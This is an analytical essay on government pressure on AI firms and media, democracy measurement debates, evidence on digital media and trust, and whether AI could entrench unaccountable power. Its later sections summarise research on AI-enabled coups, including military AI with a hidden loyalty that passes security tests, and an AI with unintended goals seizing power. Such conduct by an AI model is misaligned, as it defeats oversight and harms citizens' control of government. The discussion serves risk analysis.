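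The security concern was real, since Anthropic itself had drawn attention to Mythos's hacking abilities in April. But EFF objected that other models with similar abilities faced only voluntary review, and that the ban stopped security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and called the suggested link to the Pentagon dispute speculation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wondered whether the White House was using the law to attack the company.

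On 26 June, OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says it did so under pressure from the administration. This made retaliation a less complete explanation. Officials may have been improvising a general policy and started with the company they liked least. There is no evidence in either case that they asked for a change in how a model answers political questions.

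The government could still use its power to delay a model's release to put pressure on the developer. The developer earns nothing from the model while it waits for permission, and a rival may overtake it. The government has not published its framework for reviewing new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Without public criteria, a developer has to guess what will please officials and would struggle to show that they had treated it differently from its competitors. The Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) raised a different concern, that foreign customers would conclude they could not depend on American AI.

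### What resisted

Courts blocked several of the administration's moves, usually because they found that officials had punished someone for speech. In August 2025 a federal judge halted an FTC investigation of Media Matters, a left-wing group that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on X. In March 2026 another judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, finding that it was probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. The next month, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. In May 2026 a court found that the FTC's investigation of a transgender-health nonprofit violated the First Amendment, but the FTC still sued the organisation a month later, according to Techdirt.

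Judges can do less when companies give in, because a company that has settled no longer has a complaint to bring to court. ABC, Meta, X and YouTube all paid to end lawsuits by Trump. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* fought theirs, and neither needed approval for a merger. The BBC also refused to pay, and by July 2026, according to a Techdirt headline, its case had opened Trump's financial records to the BBC's lawyers. In October 2025 almost every large American news organisation, including the conservative Fox News, gave up its Pentagon press passes rather than accept new limits on reporting.

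The comedian Jimmy Kimmel's case shows how audiences can punish media companies for giving in to government pressure. In September 2025 Carr, the FCC chairman, used a podcast appearance to threaten action over Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, announced that it would drop the programme, and ABC suspended it the same day. Viewers cancelled subscriptions to Disney, ABC's owner, and some Republican senators criticised Carr. The programme returned to ABC within a week and to Nexstar's stations a few days later. Carr's threat was public from the start, whereas in Peru under Fujimori the public could not see the government's contracts with television channels until the regime was falling.

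The whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate were up for election on 3 November 2026. Midterm results are a poor measure of pressure on the media, because the president's party lost House seats in all but two midterms between 1946 and 2022. But AI companies and their investors quickly became large political donors during the campaign. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours more regulation. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections.

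Most of the advertising did not need to mention AI. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, for having worked at Palantir, a company that supplies software to the immigration authorities. One of Palantir's founders was among the group's donors. Legislators who see this may vote differently on the next AI bill, even if the advertisements sway few voters.

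Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's main fundraising group in 2025, according to public filings. OpenAI wanted many things from the government, but nothing on record connects the donation to a government decision. In June 2026, the administration pressed OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 despite the donation.

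## What comparisons across countries show about digital tools and democracy

Most of the cases so far come from countries that attracted attention because something had gone wrong there. These cases show how information control can work, but not how common democratic erosion is or how often digital tools contribute to it. Researchers study those questions by comparing many countries at once. This requires a measure of democracy, and researchers disagree about how much to trust the usual measures.

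### How V-Dem scores democracy

The largest expert-coded dataset on democracy comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its experts are mostly scholars who live in the country they assess or are citizens of it. They choose from a few defined answers to narrow questions, such as how much the government censors the media, rather than rating democracy as a whole. Usually at least five experts answer each question. A statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for experts who are stricter than others and giving less weight to those who often contradict the rest. The more the experts disagree, the wider the range of uncertainty around the score.

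V-Dem builds several indices from these answers, each running from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index combines the right to vote, whether officials are elected, how fair the elections are, and freedom of association and expression. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law, civil liberties, and the limits that parliament and the courts place on the executive. Both indices cover more than formal democracy, so a country's score can fall sharply even if its election law doesn't change.

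### The results for 2025

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy score for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall in any country that year. The United States now ranks 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, and even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score. Among more than 25,000 yearly scores going back to 1789, V-Dem found only 36 larger one-year falls. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

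The American decline was mainly in checks on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression, including government efforts to censor the media. The experts saw much less change in the right to vote or freedom of association. They did not reassess elections, because V-Dem scores elections only in the years when a country holds them. The 2025 election scores are therefore still based on the 2024 vote, and the midterms of November 2026 will first appear in next year's data.

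V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said in an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) that Trump had done in one year what took Orbán about four years and Erdoğan and Narendra Modi about ten. This comparison of speed does not show that the United States will go as far as those countries did, and Orbán has since lost an election.

Most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, although more had declined than improved, according to V-Dem's statement on the new data. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the same data in *Democracy Report 2026* but sound far more alarmed, writing that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. Both descriptions are accurate, because there is more than one way to average the Liberal Democracy scores.

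| Type of average | Peak | Fall since the peak | Back to the level of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Populous countries count for more | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Large economies count for more | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

India has about a sixth of the world's people but is only one of 179 countries. If its score fell by 0.3, the simple average would fall by less than 0.002, while the average weighted by population would fall by about 0.05. Other populous countries, such as Indonesia and the United States, have also become less democratic, while some of the countries that improved were small, such as Fiji and Timor-Leste.

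The weighted average better describes what most people live under, but a handful of governments largely determine it, so it is a poor guide to whether digital tools generally harm democracy.

### Freedom on the internet

Freedom House scores internet freedom separately, using 21 questions. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that from June 2025 to May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of the 38 countries in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* and better in 8. Freedom House counts this as the 16th year of global decline in a row, but this edition covers fewer countries than before because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 others.

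The United States stayed at 73 points out of 100 on Freedom House's internet score, which is compatible with its large drop in V-Dem's data. The country had already lost three points in the previous edition, and the restrictions behind that loss continued. The internet score also leaves out much of what fell most in V-Dem's data, such as Congress's oversight of the president.

Iran had the largest decline. In January 2026, protests organised partly through social media spread across the country. The authorities killed thousands of people and shut down almost the entire internet for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the Iranian authorities cut most of the population off again for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. By May, most Iranians could not use the global internet, but telecoms companies were selling a privileged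 few "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price if they agreed to surveillance.

Russia has tried to make internet shutdowns less disruptive and therefore easier to impose. In September 2025 it began a register of services that internet providers should keep running during a shutdown, including state media and the state-owned messaging app Max. In February 2026 a new law let the security service, the FSB, order shutdowns once the president issues a decree. Moscow had a 19-day mobile internet shutdown in March. But in May people reported that even services on the register were unavailable.

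Most of these methods do not depend on AI. For example, a government that controls internet providers can tell them to cut off access.

Bangladesh improved more than any other country, for the second year in a row. A mass uprising removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, and the country had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016. But the freedom to express unpopular opinions online recovered more slowly than internet access. The interim government banned Hasina's party from the February 2026 election, and by May more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges. In December 2025 mobs burned the offices of the two leading independent newspapers.

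### Have the experts become too pessimistic?

All these scores rely on people's judgement. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for signs of global decline in facts that need little judgement to record, and found few. Ruling parties had been losing elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, whereas they should lose less often if rulers were escaping democratic control. The winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limit tried to stay on in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in prison rose, but the number murdered fell.

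Little and Meng suspect that alarming news has led experts to judge the same behaviour more harshly. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but it assumes that experts' standards don't change over time. If all the experts became stricter together, scores would fall even where democracy had not weakened. Little and Meng accept that democracy has eroded in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela, and that rulers may have turned to subtler methods that Little and Meng's data would miss. But they think people who claim a global decline should have to prove it.

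The figures on journalists fit Guriev and Treisman's theory that rulers replace violence with manipulation, so fewer murders need not mean a freer press. Election results can also hide manipulation. Fidesz won re-election three times while its allies controlled much of the news, and Little and Meng's data do not distinguish those victories from those of a popular party in a country with a free press.

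V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied to the criticism in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), arguing that an objective measure can still be a bad one. Anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, for example, but North Korea does. Several of Little and Meng's measures are easy to meet, such as whether more than one party may compete. Their index also gives credit for term limits, which Turkey adopted while Erdoğan was centralising power and which many good parliamentary democracies lack.

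Knutsen and colleagues also checked V-Dem's own data for signs that its experts were generally too pessimistic, which should lower scores in most countries. Between 2012 and 2022, Electoral Democracy scores clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, while more than 100 countries showed no significant change. Scores for elections were also less likely to fall than scores for censorship or freedom of expression. These results are good evidence against uniform pessimism, though experts might still be too harsh on the countries that are most in the news.

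Their second test relies on experts being able to revise their old scores. Experts who had become stricter should have marked down earlier years too, but fewer than 1.4 percent changed any score from 2019 onwards, and those who did were not consistently more negative. This test is weaker, because few people go back and correct old answers even when their views have changed. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at once, the model probably could not correct for it.

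In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked a random half of the experts about the global trend before asking about their own countries. On a scale from 0 (a large decline) to 1 (a large improvement), this group rated the trend in their own countries at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference could be due to chance. However, the experts who were asked about the global trend first rated their country's restaurants significantly lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71.

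Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their view of the world separate from their professional judgement, but the result is less reassuring than that. The 95 percent confidence interval for democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the true effect could be as large as the one on restaurants. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of worrying headlines. The scores the experts had given are better evidence for the conclusion, because they matched the experts' opinions of their own country more closely than their opinions of the world.

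*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which also relies on indicators that anyone can observe, finds no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy. V-Dem's own simple average is similar, having fallen by only about 0.04 from its peak. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a small global decline is real. It matters less for the United States in 2025, because the fall there was much larger and experts' impressions were not the only evidence for it. Courts had also found that officials had probably punished companies and organisations for their speech.

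### Digital media and political attitudes

Even a perfect measure of democracy would not show what caused a decline. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on how digital media use relates to political attitudes and behaviour, from a search that ended in September 2021. It classifies 354 associations with the ten most-studied outcomes as good or bad for democracy.

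Studies across countries linked digital media to both benefits and harms for democracy. People who used digital media more tended to take part in politics more and, less consistently, to know more about it. They also tended to trust institutions less, and a clear majority of studies linked digital media to more polarisation, populism and hate. The benefits were more common in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms were more common in established democracies.

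For outcomes that included participation, knowledge and trust, the studies reported 122 helpful associations and 47 harmful ones. Studies that did not share their data reported 103 helpful associations and 33 harmful ones, while those that did reported 19 and 14. The apparent benefits may therefore be somewhat exaggerated. Counting results also treats a small survey the same as a large experiment, and does not show how big any effect was.

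Only 24 of the articles could separate cause from correlation. Most of them agreed with the wider literature that digital media increased participation and knowledge but also increased polarisation and reduced trust. The effects often depended on local conditions. In Russia, for example, social media led to more xenophobic violence only in places where nationalist feeling was already strong.

Falling trust may endanger an established democracy, but under a dictatorship it may be a step towards reform, so Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues left readers to judge what it means in autocracies. They also excluded research on institutions and on how politicians behave, so their review provides evidence about citizens' attitudes and behaviour but does not show whether digital media make a government harder to remove.

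In *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025) repeated the review and reproduced its main findings. They also added 110 papers published up to March 2024, which was too early to include much evidence about chatbots. In *Digital media* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025), Lisa Oswald, one of the original reviewers, welcomed the result but described the growing evidence as correlational and said researchers still urgently needed to learn "What causes what?"

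### Mobile internet and trust in government

Some of the best evidence comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They divided the countries into 2,232 regions and checked whether trust in government fell more where coverage grew faster. Because they followed the same regions over time, lasting differences between regions could not explain any link between coverage and trust.

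In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access to 3G during the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and increased the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) compares the effect on government approval to that of a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

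Guriev and colleagues used lightning to rule out the possibility that 3G arrived first in places where governments were about to become unpopular anyway. Lightning damages network equipment and makes it more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with many strikes, especially in poorer countries. Lightning has nothing to do with a government's popularity. When the researchers used only the differences in coverage predicted from lightning, they again found that 3G reduced approval, and by more than in their main analysis. They also found that approval had not begun to fall before 3G arrived, and that the older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any web pages, did not reduce it.

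3G brought more people online everywhere, but it reduced approval of the government only in countries that did not censor the internet. Among those countries, the effect was larger where the government controlled newspapers and broadcasting, presumably because people there had more to learn. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval. Corruption scandals also damaged a government's reputation more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. These results suggest that what people learned about their governments was often true, although Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed.

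The finding on censorship is less secure than the main result. Lightning affected how fast 3G spread but not which governments censored the internet, and those governments differ from others in many ways. People in repressive countries may also have lost trust and hidden it from the interviewers. Still, Guriev and Treisman's theory of informational autocracy predicts this pattern. In their theory, a ruler who relies on controlling the news loses support when people find another source, unless he can control that source too.

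In 2020, The Moscow Times' *Russia's Mixed Censorship Model Is a Boon for Online Activism* described Russia as the kind of country where the effect was strongest, because the state controlled traditional media while the internet was comparatively free. The Russian government has since taken away much of that online freedom. It may have done so to protect its popularity, though the war in Ukraine gave it other reasons.

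Guriev and colleagues also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. Ten years of 3G expansion reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information about corruption does not explain why only populists benefited. 3G helped voters punish governments, and it also helped parties that campaign against the political establishment, some of which may weaken democracy if they win.

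### Which came first, the tools or the decline?

Information control and democratic erosion often occur together. Nord and colleagues find that governments in 32 of the 44 countries becoming more autocratic have increased media censorship. According to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* (2026), 28 of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) reports that its global averages for media freedom and personal expression have fallen by 15 and 17 percent, respectively, in 20 years. These declines were among the largest in the 25 freedoms it tracks.

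Some of this overlap is true by definition, because censorship itself lowers a country's democracy score. A government that censors more will appear less democratic even if nothing else changes. To test whether censorship leads to further decline, researchers have to look at outcomes that do not include it, such as the independence of courts.

A decline in democracy may also lead a government to adopt digital tools, rather than the reverse. Suppose a government takes over the courts in 2022, buys surveillance software in 2023 and jails its opponents in 2024. A comparison across countries will link the software to the decline in democracy, even if the government would have jailed the same people without it. Checking that the purchase came before the arrests does not rule this out, because the government may have bought the software to prepare for them. Researchers need a factor unrelated to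 politics that affects how soon countries adopt the technology, as lightning did for 3G.

The evidence on AI has not reached that standard. Beraja and colleagues linked imports of Chinese surveillance AI to worsening elections, and Waight and colleagues linked low press freedom to chatbots that favour the government, but both links are only correlations. The second also concerns chatbots' answers, not what happened to democracy.

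Having AI surveillance technology does not distinguish bad governments from good ones. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance. They included 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies, probably in part because democracies tend to be richer. How a government uses AI depends on its aims and on whether courts and voters can restrain it, so the effect of the technology itself is hard to isolate.

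### Where the causal evidence runs out

Researchers have shown cause for some links in the chain from information control to lasting power, but mostly for the earlier ones.

| Link | Best evidence | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An actor gains control of a channel | Contracts, laws and company records | Yes, in individual cases |
| What people see changes | The experiment on X's feed, and a model trained on scripted Chinese news | Yes |
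| People's beliefs or ability to coordinate change | Experiments with X and chatbots, the spread of 3G, and police AI in China | Yes, though the effects vary and many fade |
| Officials become harder to remove or restrain | European elections as 3G spread, and imports of surveillance AI | Only for 3G, which made governments easier to remove |
| Officials use that freedom to gain more control | The order of events in individual countries | No |

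The European results are the closest thing to causal evidence on how information affects whether governments are removed, but they concern increases in information. Restricting information may not protect a government as much as increasing it hurts one, because people who have already learned that their government is corrupt will not forget it when a website disappears. Censorship may also anger people who would otherwise have paid little attention.

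The last link is the hardest to test, because governments also tighten control when they feel threatened. In January, for example, Iran's rulers cut off the internet to stop an uprising. Annual scores are too coarse to show whether the control or the threat came first. V-Dem's figures describe each country on 31 December, so they cannot show whether a shutdown in January came before or after that month's protests.

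## Could AI make a loss of democratic control permanent?

Governments that control information still depend on people who can turn against them. In Peru, Montesinos's bookkeeper stole the tape that ended the regime, and in 2026 Hungarian voters removed a party whose allies controlled much of the news. Several researchers argue that advanced AI could end this dependence and remove most of the ways citizens have got rid of bad governments. Experiments can't settle this forecast, but there is evidence on each of its premises.

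### The argument step by step

1. Rulers have needed large numbers of people to censor, inform on others, run the administration, fight and pay taxes. Those people could refuse.
2. AI can do a growing share of this work.
3. Rulers who need fewer people have less reason to answer to them.
4. Control of information can keep citizens from noticing the change, or from acting together, while they still have the power to stop it.
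5. Once citizens have lost that power, they have no way to get it back.

The last step of the argument is the hardest to defend, because a government that no longer needs most of its citizens could still fall to a foreign enemy or a quarrel among its leaders.

### Drift, plot or collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose democratic control without anyone intending it. People influence the economy and the state openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to both. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so an economy that ignored them would not function. But a company may replace its staff with AI to keep up with competitors, a ministry to save money, and an army because a rival army has done so. Each decision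 can be sensible, but together they leave people with much less influence.

Some remedies would make people more dependent on the state. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food, but the state no longer needs their work for revenue, and it can threaten to stop paying them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live comfortably, with less crime and better public services, while their votes have less and less effect. In the absolute kind, people can no longer protect their basic freedoms or even be sure of meeting their basic needs.

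*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group or a single person could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military AI systems, which would pass security tests and later act on that loyalty. A few insiders could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning until nobody could stop them.

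Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each plotter has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot that needs 500 people then has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 10 has a 90 percent chance. Real plotters are not independent, because they choose people they trust and watch each other, but a smaller plot is still easier to keep secret.

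But the plotters would have to trust the AI. A comment posted under *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way cannot easily use people to keep the AI under control. If the AI had goals its makers did not intend, it could then take the power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it would make a coup more dangerous if reckless plotters went ahead anyway.

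*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues for a third possibility, that smaller harms could accumulate and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. Most writers on catastrophic AI risk instead imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. In the paper's imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven attack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot cooperate to prevent wars.

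A collapse is almost the opposite of a state that runs smoothly without its citizens. It would probably destroy the data centres and cameras a ruler depended on, so it would not by itself keep anyone in power. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's societies are far more interconnected, as the Covid pandemic showed. Interconnection would make a crisis spread quickly, but it doesn't follow that nobody could recover. Covid disrupted nearly every economy, and most were growing again within two years.

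### How much protection refusal has given

Surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 informants, together roughly one in 60 of the country's some 16 million people. That autumn the security forces did not fire on the crowds in Leipzig, and the regime fell within weeks. In August 2024, according to Reuters, Bangladesh's generals decided that their soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day.

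But people often do not refuse. Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s with an army, police and bureaucracy made up entirely of people. A soldier who disobeys alone will probably go to prison, so he needs reason to think that others will disobey too. People may be able to stop a government that depends on them, but many governments have survived by preventing them from doing so.

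If AI removed that chance, people in established democracies would lose more than North Koreans would. A president who wants to ignore an election result now needs thousands of officials and officers to go along, and in a democracy many of them have sworn to uphold the constitution and can refuse publicly.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI has advanced furthest in censorship and surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI. AI can also do a lot of office work, but it is less useful for telling a ruler what frightened people really think.

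Replacing soldiers and police officers is harder. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes autonomous weapons as still largely in development. Russia and Ukraine used huge numbers of drones against each other but still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Software alone also cannot guard prisons or repair power lines.

Some economists expect AI to leave most people in work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI would most likely lower many people's wages without creating "a completely workless future". AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. Their forecast could still be right, because companies and ministries may take years to reorganise around a new technology, and laws often require a human to sign a decision. Slow adoption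 would give citizens more time to respond, but it would also make the change less noticeable.

Partial automation may even strengthen the position of the remaining workers. If a government needs only 1,000 engineers to keep its systems running, each of them becomes as hard to replace as a popular television channel was for Montesinos. The government would still have to keep these engineers satisfied, but it could do so by making them rich while ignoring everyone else.

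It would also depend on whoever supplied the AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to the few companies that make advanced chips, run large cloud services and train the best models. Any of these can refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with a coup, so that AI could refuse orders somewhat as soldiers can. This safeguard depends on who controls training, because a developer who wanted to seize power could omit it, and a government could demand a version without it.

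### Would rulers who need people less answer to them less?

The usual evidence comes from countries that depend on oil. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get most of their income from selling a resource rather than taxing their people. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less democratic. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that depends on AI profits to behave similarly. They contrast this with South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments invested in schools because they needed educated workers. They think this investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

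The evidence on oil is weaker than this comparison suggests. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken over the oil income that foreign companies used to control. If they are right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. A government that receives them directly needs taxpayers less, while one that has to tax a few AI companies may come to depend on them instead.

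Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They rarely fight or strike, and they often receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in rich democracies are very careful not to offend them because they vote. Citizens who had lost their economic importance might keep their political power in the same way. But votes have this effect only while officials count them honestly and losers leave office. Courts, civil servants and ultimately soldiers ensure this, and AI might replace these people. Pensioners also have working children and grandchildren who would object if a government took away pensioners' right to vote.

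Carvalho thinks dependence explains much of the twentieth century's social reform. Governments built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions, and paid for public education because industry needed skilled workers. If capable AI and robots ended the need for those workers, elites would gain from undoing the reforms and would have little reason to pay everyone a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, sees a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands over control to AI and dies out as a result. Neither view comes from a calculation that others could check.

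The argument also leaves out what rulers want. People in power may care about their country or their reputation, and many have kept promises that required sacrifice to groups that could not hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition removes leaders who make such sacrifices. That reply is convincing for companies in a competitive market, but less so for a rich country with a secure army, which could treat its people well for a long time.

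### Does information matter, or only dependence?

Control of information matters most while citizens are losing their leverage over the government but can still vote, strike or refuse orders, because to use that leverage they have to realise what is happening and act together. Before that, when they still have plenty of leverage, propaganda might fail anyway, as it did in Hungary. Once they have none, knowing the truth about their government would not help them much.

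Gradual disempowerment would be easy to overlook because elections would continue, the economy would grow and each new use of AI would seem minor. A government would not need to tell many lies, because there would be no single event to hide. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to rely increasingly on AI for news, analysis and companionship. The companies and governments that control those systems would then influence how people understood their loss of power.

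In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion barely changed people's opinions, which suggests that this influence has limits. A chatbot that many people rely on might still leave a subject out, which could be more effective than arguing, but nobody has tested how well omission works over years.

Preventing people from coordinating may take less skill than persuading them. Iran cut off the internet, and China's police can use cameras to identify people at a protest. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with better AI could predict unrest and stop it before it began. Such a state probably could not predict a sudden protest, since the protesters often do not know a week earlier that they will join. A government could more easily watch the few hundred people who usually organise protests, which might be enough to stop a planned strike but not a spontaneous riot.

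### What could keep power spread out

Competition between companies would make it harder for one person to control all the best AI, but it would not necessarily help citizens. Carvalho's forecast of enormous companies depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leaders, but the forecast that elites will stop needing workers does not depend on this. Ten competing companies could all replace their staff with AI, and competition would push them to do it sooner.

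Political rivals have often sought public support against each other. A party or faction that would lose out if the public were excluded has a reason to defend elections, whether or not it cares about democracy. This protection lasts as long as public support helps to win power. Economic elites also lose their position, even when they start out rich and powerful, as England's landowners did when manufacturers overtook them during industrialisation. The people who own AI today may therefore not control it in 50 years, but ordinary citizens would not automatically benefit from the change.

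Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, so its developer cannot switch it off or secretly change its answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that such models now approach the best closed ones, and that one capable country could adapt a model for a whole region. But running them still takes chips from a few suppliers, and institutions tend to buy whichever product is most convenient. Governments can also download open models, and if power depends on how many copies someone can run, a government with a million times more chips than a citizen keeps most of its advantage. Open models do not give citizens military power either, so they help people more with finding information and organising than with resisting force.

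AI can also help citizens take part in politics. In 2024, advertisements impersonating famous people were spreading on social media in Taiwan. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Taiwan brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online groups, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law based on the result, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. Audrey Tang, a co-author of the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister at the time. The law itself probably did more than the software to reduce the advertisements. The method also worked because the government wanted to listen. A government that did not could use the same software to summarise public complaints for the police.

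Societies have adapted to disruptive technologies before, including the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI may leave them years rather than decades to adapt, and that it could weaken the institutions that would have to change. Unlike earlier threats, they say, AI could also reduce people's economic, military, political and ideological power at the same time. In the past, workers facing a hostile government could still strike, and people without money could still spread ideas. These differences are a good reason not to rely on history, but they are not evidence that adaptation will fail. Elections, courts and unions still work in many countries, and they can regulate AI before it becomes powerful enough to threaten them.

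### Weak institutions and other catastrophes

Even a temporary loss of democratic control could do great harm. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI is already what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with without being one itself. Feeds that polarise voters make politicians less willing to compromise, so parliaments struggle to pass laws on long-term dangers. During a pandemic, people who distrust the authorities may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine. False information about the climate can delay action on it, and an AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers.

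They also say that a lasting repressive regime would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify causes but do not estimate how large their effects are, and they deliberately leave out how AI might reduce the same risks. Some of the weaknesses they mention have little to do with AI. For example, the United Nations convention against biological weapons had an annual budget of only $1.4 million. An authoritarian government can impose a quarantine quickly, so it does not always handle disasters worse than a democracy, but it may learn of the danger late. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus.

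### What "permanent" would require

Even a very stable regime usually falls in the end. A government with a 2 percent chance of losing power each year has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, its chance of lasting a century would rise to 90 percent. People alive at the start would see little difference between such a regime and a permanent one, but it would still fall eventually. To be permanent, a regime would have to keep its risk of falling close to zero forever.

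To be permanent, a regime would have to survive the death of its leader, which has often divided the people around him. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, partly because the king and prime minister who followed him wanted it to. The regime would also have to deter foreign rivals, keep its chips and power plants working, and prevent its own AI from failing or turning against it.

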